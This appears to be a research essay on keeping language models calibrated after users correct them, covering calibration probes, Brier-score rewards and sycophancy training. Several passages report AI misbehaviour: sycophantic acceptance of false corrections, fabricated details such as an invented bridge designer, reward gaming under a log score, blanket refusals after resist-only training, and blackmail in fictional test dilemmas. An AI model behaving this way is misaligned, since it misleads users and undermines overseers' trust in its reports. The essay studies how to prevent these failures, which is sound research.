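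Measuring **fabrication** requires checking every specific claim in the answer, including hedged ones. Questions about real bridges have reference answers, but the test should also include some questions with no answer on record, such as the cost of a bridge whose accounts are lost. Any exact figure given in response to these is unsupported. Fabrications should be counted per answer as well as per claim, because a longer answer can contain more of them even if the same share of its claims is true.

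Some outputs will be unreadable, for instance because the model ran out of space, and dropping them can bias the result if one version produces more of them. Ni calculated each result twice, first counting every unfinished output against it and then counting every one for it. If 2% of the answers after a correction were unreadable, the carry-over effect could move by up to 0.04 in total, nearly the size of the effect the experiment is designed to detect, because confidence minus correctness can be anything from −1 to 1.

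### Results that would count against the effect

The most direct evidence against the carry-over effect would be a precise estimate near zero. A small study that finds no significant effect shows very little either way. With 784 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 0.035, so an estimate of 0.00 would rule out an effect of 0.05, but an estimate of 0.02 would not.

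A clearly negative estimate would be even stronger evidence against the effect, especially if the model also hedged and abstained more often after corrections. That would suggest that accepting corrections makes models more careful.

Other results would confirm that the model becomes more overconfident but cast doubt on the concession as the cause. If overconfidence were as high when the user stated the date at the start, the date itself would be the more likely cause. If agreement raised overconfidence as much as a correction did, the model would be responding to any verdict from the user. If the effect appeared only after false corrections, and only because accuracy fell, false information would be spreading to related answers, which is a different problem from misplaced confidence. And if the effect disappeared once the experimenter paired each accepted correction with a neutral copy of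 the same conversation, it would have come from the choice of conversations.

The experimenter should write down these interpretations before generating any answers, along with the main measure and the smallest effect that would matter. Tran did something similar, predicting that stated confidence would rise when a user pushed a wrong answer. Confidence fell by 0.17, and Tran reported that the prediction had failed.

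## What training or prompting would keep a model calibrated after a correction?

Nobody appears to have trained a model specifically to stay calibrated about related claims after a correction. Existing methods address parts of the problem, such as estimating confidence partway through a conversation or deciding which corrections to accept, and a developer could combine them.

### A calibrator that reads the whole conversation

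Zhang and colleagues, whose persuasive messages made Llama-3.1-8B overconfident about disputed answers, also built a tool that gives a better estimate of the model's confidence. The tool, MTCal, is a small two-layer network that serves as a probe. They trained it as follows:

1. Ask the model 800 questions and challenge each answer for up to five turns, stopping as soon as the model changes its answer.
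2. Sort the answers from each turn into groups with similar sequence likelihood.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each group.
4. Train the probe to predict that accuracy from the model's internal activations, averaged over the conversation. The language model itself doesn't change.

If second-turn answers with a likelihood of 80% to 90% are right only 45% of the time, the probe's target for each of those answers is 0.45. Training on the ECE directly wouldn't work, because sorting answers into groups makes it jump instead of changing smoothly. Training on right-or-wrong labels is possible, but the researchers argue that it pushes the probe towards extreme scores.

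The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA after the first challenge, in percentage points.

| Source of the confidence score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 41.7 | 58.2 | 30.9 |
| P(True) | 32.5 | 38.3 | 27.4 |
| Sequence likelihood | 26.4 | 33.4 | 15.5 |
| Similar probe, trained on all turns pooled together | 21.3 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| MTCal | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

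For Llama, replacing sequence likelihood with MTCal cut the error from 26.4 points to 2.3. Most of the gain came from grouping the answers by turn, since the version that pooled answers across turns still had an error of 21.3 points. A probe trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on the other two question sets as probes trained on those sets.

But a low ECE doesn't show that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), also depends on that ability. For Llama on TriviaQA, the score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200.

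The main limitation here is that each training conversation ended when the model changed its answer, so the probe was never trained on turns after a concession or on conversations that moved to a new question. In one of the researchers' examples, the model answered that Henry IV was the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's score rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model repeated this answer through two challenges, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont. If the probe has learned that answers changed under pressure are usually wrong, it may score a correct new date for Harnley Bridge too low. Its score for the designer's name could be too high or too low.

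MTCal also corrects a confidence score without changing the model's wording. The reply would still state without a hedge that Thomas Ellery designed the bridge, alongside a separate score of 20%. Because each turn gets only one score, it couldn't distinguish the doubtful claim about the designer from the correct one about the river.

### Using the score to choose the answer

ConfChat, from the same study, uses MTCal's scores to influence what the model writes. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and calculates a score for each:

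$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{probability} + 0.6 \times \text{MTCal confidence}$$

Suppose each date is a single token. After a challenge, 1934 has a probability of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.4, so it scores 0.48. The original answer, 1931, has a probability of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.7, so it scores 0.54 and wins. From the second turn onwards, ConfChat also brings back the candidates from the first turn. If a token is a candidate in both turns, ConfChat adds its two scores.

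ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3% on average and kept accuracy fairly stable as the challenges continued. But those challenges never supplied the right answer, so the test couldn't show whether ConfChat makes a model reject true corrections. The formula suggests it could. If 1931 scored 0.54 in both turns, its total would be 1.08. A date that wasn't among the first-turn candidates can score at most 1, so it would lose to 1931 even if the model and the probe both gave it full confidence.

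The method would also need changes to handle a new question, because the candidates from the first turn would be dates when the user was now asking for a designer. It is slow because it estimates confidence for five candidates at every step.

### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Developers could instead train the model itself to report accurate confidence. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the speaker's real one. The Brier score is the usual choice. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being right. The expected squared error is:

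- For stating 90%: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.
- For stating 60%: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

No other stated probability gives an expected squared error below 0.24. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. Only the second term depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q = p$.

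A model rewarded only for accurate confidence could score well by giving obviously wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore give one point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. They prove that the best strategy is then to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The proof requires a bounded penalty. The logarithmic score also favors stating the true probability, but its penalty has no limit, so a model can score higher by giving an obviously wrong answer.

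Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ellery designed Harnley Bridge. The table shows the expected reward for three possible replies.

| Reply | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Ellery, states 90% | 0.10 | −0.63 | −1.98 |
| Names Ellery, states 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| Names someone it knows is wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

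The correctness reward gives the first two replies the same score, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence. The Brier version scores the honest guess much higher than the overconfident one. But naming Ellery still raises the score slightly, so this reward doesn't stop the model from inventing a designer, though it does encourage the model to give the invented name a low confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two passages, but removed one or both passages from many of the prompts. The model therefore had to recognise when it lacked the evidence to answer, as it should when a user asks who designed the bridge.

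| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task. On six other sets of questions, it roughly halved the error, while the correctness reward alone made it worse. The expected calibration error on those sets was still large, at 0.21, so much of the improvement didn't transfer.

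Several later methods build on the same idea. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward by averaging over hypothetical users with different tolerances for error. This suggests that a product could deal with Ellery by withholding any answer whose stated confidence falls below the user's threshold. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score to fine-tune the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence levels. *LoVeC* (2025) rewards a separate confidence score for each statement in a long answer, which would let a model state high confidence in the date and low confidence in the designer.

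*RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning. But the Brier term may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines that term with rewards that depend on the model's confidence across many questions, and reports that removing the Brier term made little difference or helped.

All these methods seem to train on single questions, and no published version appears to reward calibration in later turns. Extending them to later turns is simple in principle, because a model perfectly calibrated after both corrections and neutral turns would have no overconfidence in either case, and so no carry-over effect. But the reward would have to apply to answers in such conversations, because calibration learned elsewhere transfers only partly.

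A calibrated percentage also doesn't guarantee calibrated wording. In Liu and Cohan's study of hedges, the phrases a model used within one task reflected similar levels of confidence. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of confidence across phrases was only about 16% of the average. A developer could instead have the software convert the model's percentage into a fixed phrase, such as "I don't have reliable information about this" for anything below 30%.

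### Teaching a model which corrections to accept

A false correction can make the next answer less accurate, so part of the solution is for models to accept fewer false corrections without rejecting true ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, each model wrote several alternative replies, some under instructions to be accepting and others under instructions to resist. These alternatives formed a branching tree of conversations.

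The researchers scored each reply by counting the right answers in it and in all the turns that followed from it. They then compared alternative replies to the same message and trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their balanced version used equal numbers of examples where the model should accept and where it should resist. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new conversations of the same kind.

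| Training | Right when it should keep its answer | Right when it should switch | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Examples of accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Examples of resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist corrections left it almost unable to accept a true one, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all. Training it both to resist and to accept corrections improved both skills. When a user asked "Are you sure?", accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% for the model without this training but stayed at about 73% for the model trained on both.

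In a smaller model with the same training, whether the model switched answers depended mainly on how probable it found each one. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect. That is encouraging if models tend to match a user's certainty, but it helps little in the Harnley Bridge case, where the model may find 1931 and 1934 about equally probable.

Later results are less encouraging. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. In some conversations the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, and in others the model received a reference note that supported the right answer. On one fact-checking set, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure made it abandon right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but also made it use good evidence about 50 points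 less often.

Training on both skills together failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B yielded least before training, but training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four question sets. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why changing one disturbs the other. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier study may have done better because it is larger, or because its test conversations came from the same process as its training data.

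Many real corrections are true but come without evidence, such as "It opened in 1934". A model that learns to treat every unsupported correction as pressure will reject these true ones too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested a similar case, in which a user tentatively suggests the right answer after the model makes an error. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these suggestions. Models whose reasoning was trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method accepted 65% to 80%.

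None of this training directly affects how a model answers the next question. A model could correctly accept or reject every date a user offers and still make up the designer's name.

### Training for the same answer with and without a correction

Consistency training comes closer to targeting the carry-over effect. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain question, then added an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version trained the model's internal activations to match those from the plain question. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

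For corrections, the plain version would be a conversation with a neutral turn, and the version with the cue would be the same conversation with an accepted correction instead. The developer would record the model's answer about the designer after the neutral turn, including any hedges, and train the model to give the same answer after the correction. This training requires no reference answers, so it would work even for bridges whose designers nobody has recorded.

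The activation method could also fit here. Irpan and colleagues compared activations only over the last stretch of text that the two prompts shared, which in this case would include the question "Who designed it?"

But consistency training only teaches the model to respond after a correction as it already does after a neutral turn. If it confidently names Ellery after a neutral turn, it will learn to name him just as confidently after a correction. The training would remove the carry-over effect but not the fabrication. Adding a Brier-type reward would address the overconfidence present in both cases.

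The method would also suppress changes that the model should make. If the new date means that Marsh, not Holt, probably opened the bridge, the model should change its answer. Developers should therefore use this training only for questions whose answers depend almost not at all on the corrected fact.

### A recipe for training data

A training set for this problem could reuse much of the test's design. Each item would begin with a question and the model's answer, then continue in three versions, with a true correction, a false correction or no correction. Each version would end with the same questions about related claims, and the calibration reward would depend on the model's answers to them.

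1. Estimate the difficulty of each neighbouring question by asking it, say, 20 times after a neutral turn. If the model is right 16 times, the question has a difficulty score of 0.8.
2. Use the same mix of easy, hard and unanswerable questions after each type of correction. If harder questions mostly followed corrections, the model could learn to sound doubtful after any correction without assessing the question.
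3. Let the model write its own replies to the corrections, and vary how users word them. Some users should offer evidence, and others should simply state a date.
4. Reward the disputed answer for being right, whether that means accepting the correction or rejecting it. Reward each later answer for being right, minus the squared error of its stated confidence.
5. Check every specific name, date and figure in the later answers, and subtract points for unsupported ones that the model doesn't hedge.

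Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave each reply credit for the right answers that followed it. The fourth step could add similar scoring, giving a concession credit if it led to better-calibrated answers. The model might then learn to write "You're right, it opened in 1934, though I can't confirm the other details" if that improved its calibration on the next question.

In real conversations, users probably correct models more often about obscure subjects, so a correction is some evidence that the next question is hard. The equal mix of difficulty doesn't reflect this, but a developer could later adjust the mix to match real use.

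Developers who train on preference pairs should also make sure that the model writing the preferred replies is less sycophantic than the one writing the rejected replies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during its DPO stage. Across 15 trained models, sycophancy depended strongly on how sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred replies was relative to the one that wrote the rejected replies. As the title suggests, sycophancy can transfer this way even when the text looks neutral.

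*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared its training against sycophancy with a useful control, a sham version that used the same prompts but randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies. Any change that appears in both versions comes from training itself, not from learning to avoid sycophancy. Each run used 1,000 pairs and took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, so a first trial on a small model would take little compute. A second control could apply the same calibration reward to conversations without corrections. If that worked equally well, the training data would not need to include corrections.

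### Failures to watch for

A model might learn to hedge on every question. Suppose it gets 80% of the easy neighbouring questions right and 20% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. If it states 50% confidence for all of them, its ECE is zero, the same as if it stated 80% for the easy ones and 20% for the hard ones. But its average squared error is 0.25 instead of 0.16, and its AUROC is 0.5 instead of 0.8. A Brier-type reward therefore discourages blanket hedging, but a developer who checked only the ECE wouldn't notice it.

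A training or prompting method can also appear to work because it makes the model refuse valid corrections. A model that rejected every correction would have no accepted corrections, so it could show no carry-over effect. Any report of a reduced effect should include how often the model accepts true corrections.

The third danger is that the improvement appears only in conversations that resemble the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found this when they tried to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also discussed the model's values and reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. However, training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour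 in separate audits.

Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. This is only an analogy, because blackmail is very different from calibration. It suggests that the training replies should sometimes explain why a corrected date doesn't support a claim about the designer, and that the data should include situations that look nothing like the test.

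*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to teach reasons. Before the usual alignment training, the researchers train a model on documents that discuss how it should behave, which changes what the model later learns from the same examples. A developer could include documents on what a correction does and doesn't establish.

Training methods can transfer beyond the setting they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten failures, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. How training generalises is still an open question, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, includes it in the basic science that Anthropic's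 interpretability team is pursuing.

The test should therefore differ from the training data in more than its subjects. If the training used trivia and percentages, the test could use long free-text replies, or programming sessions in which an error message, rather than a user, corrects the model. It should also use several system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) trained models on harmful replies while using methods meant to stop them from picking up the behaviour. The models still showed some harmful behaviour, but much of it disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one in training, so a test with a single prompt can be misleading.

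### What a prompt or product can do without retraining

The simplest option is a standing instruction to be careful. Zhang and colleagues tested a reminder telling the model to beware of malicious users and check its own knowledge. It protected accuracy less well than adding the model's confidence score to each of its earlier replies, and ConfChat did better than both. These tests measured accuracy on the disputed question, so they don't show whether either prompt would improve calibration on the next question. Lathkar's humility prompt is closer to what is needed, but nobody has tested it properly on a single model.

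Letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers may help more. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the effect of a challenge depends on how much the model can write before answering. When it has space to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to correct itself. Zhang and colleagues' persuasion experiments limited every answer to one to four words, which may have made the damage look worse than it would be in an ordinary chat.

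Reasoning is only a partial solution. In the 2025 study of tentative suggestions, Llama 2 accepted 75% of valid corrections when asked to reason step by step, but the prompt did poorly at preventing sycophancy because the model also found reasons to accept false suggestions.

A product could also answer the next question in a separate chat. When the user asks who designed the bridge, the software could send the model only that question and the corrected date. The model's earlier error, the user's objection and the apology then couldn't affect its confidence. Dutta and colleagues found that new chats helped models recover facts they already knew, but no one has tried this with related questions. The software would also have to copy over anything else the question depends on, such as which Harnley Bridge the user means.

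Asking the question several times in that separate chat would show how much the answers vary. If the model names Ellery twice and three other engineers once each, the product could report that it has no reliable answer. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers was a strong default for calibration in the guessing games. It did less well in the persuasion study, where its ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA was 28.1 points after a challenge, slightly worse than the ECE for sequence likelihood. Checking agreement would also miss an invented answer that the model repeats every time.

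Searching for a source is the most direct check because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate in Fan and colleagues' conversations. A product could require a source for every new name, date or figure and label any without one as unverified. The user would then see the new opening date, a note that the search found no source for the designer's name, and perhaps the address of the county archive.
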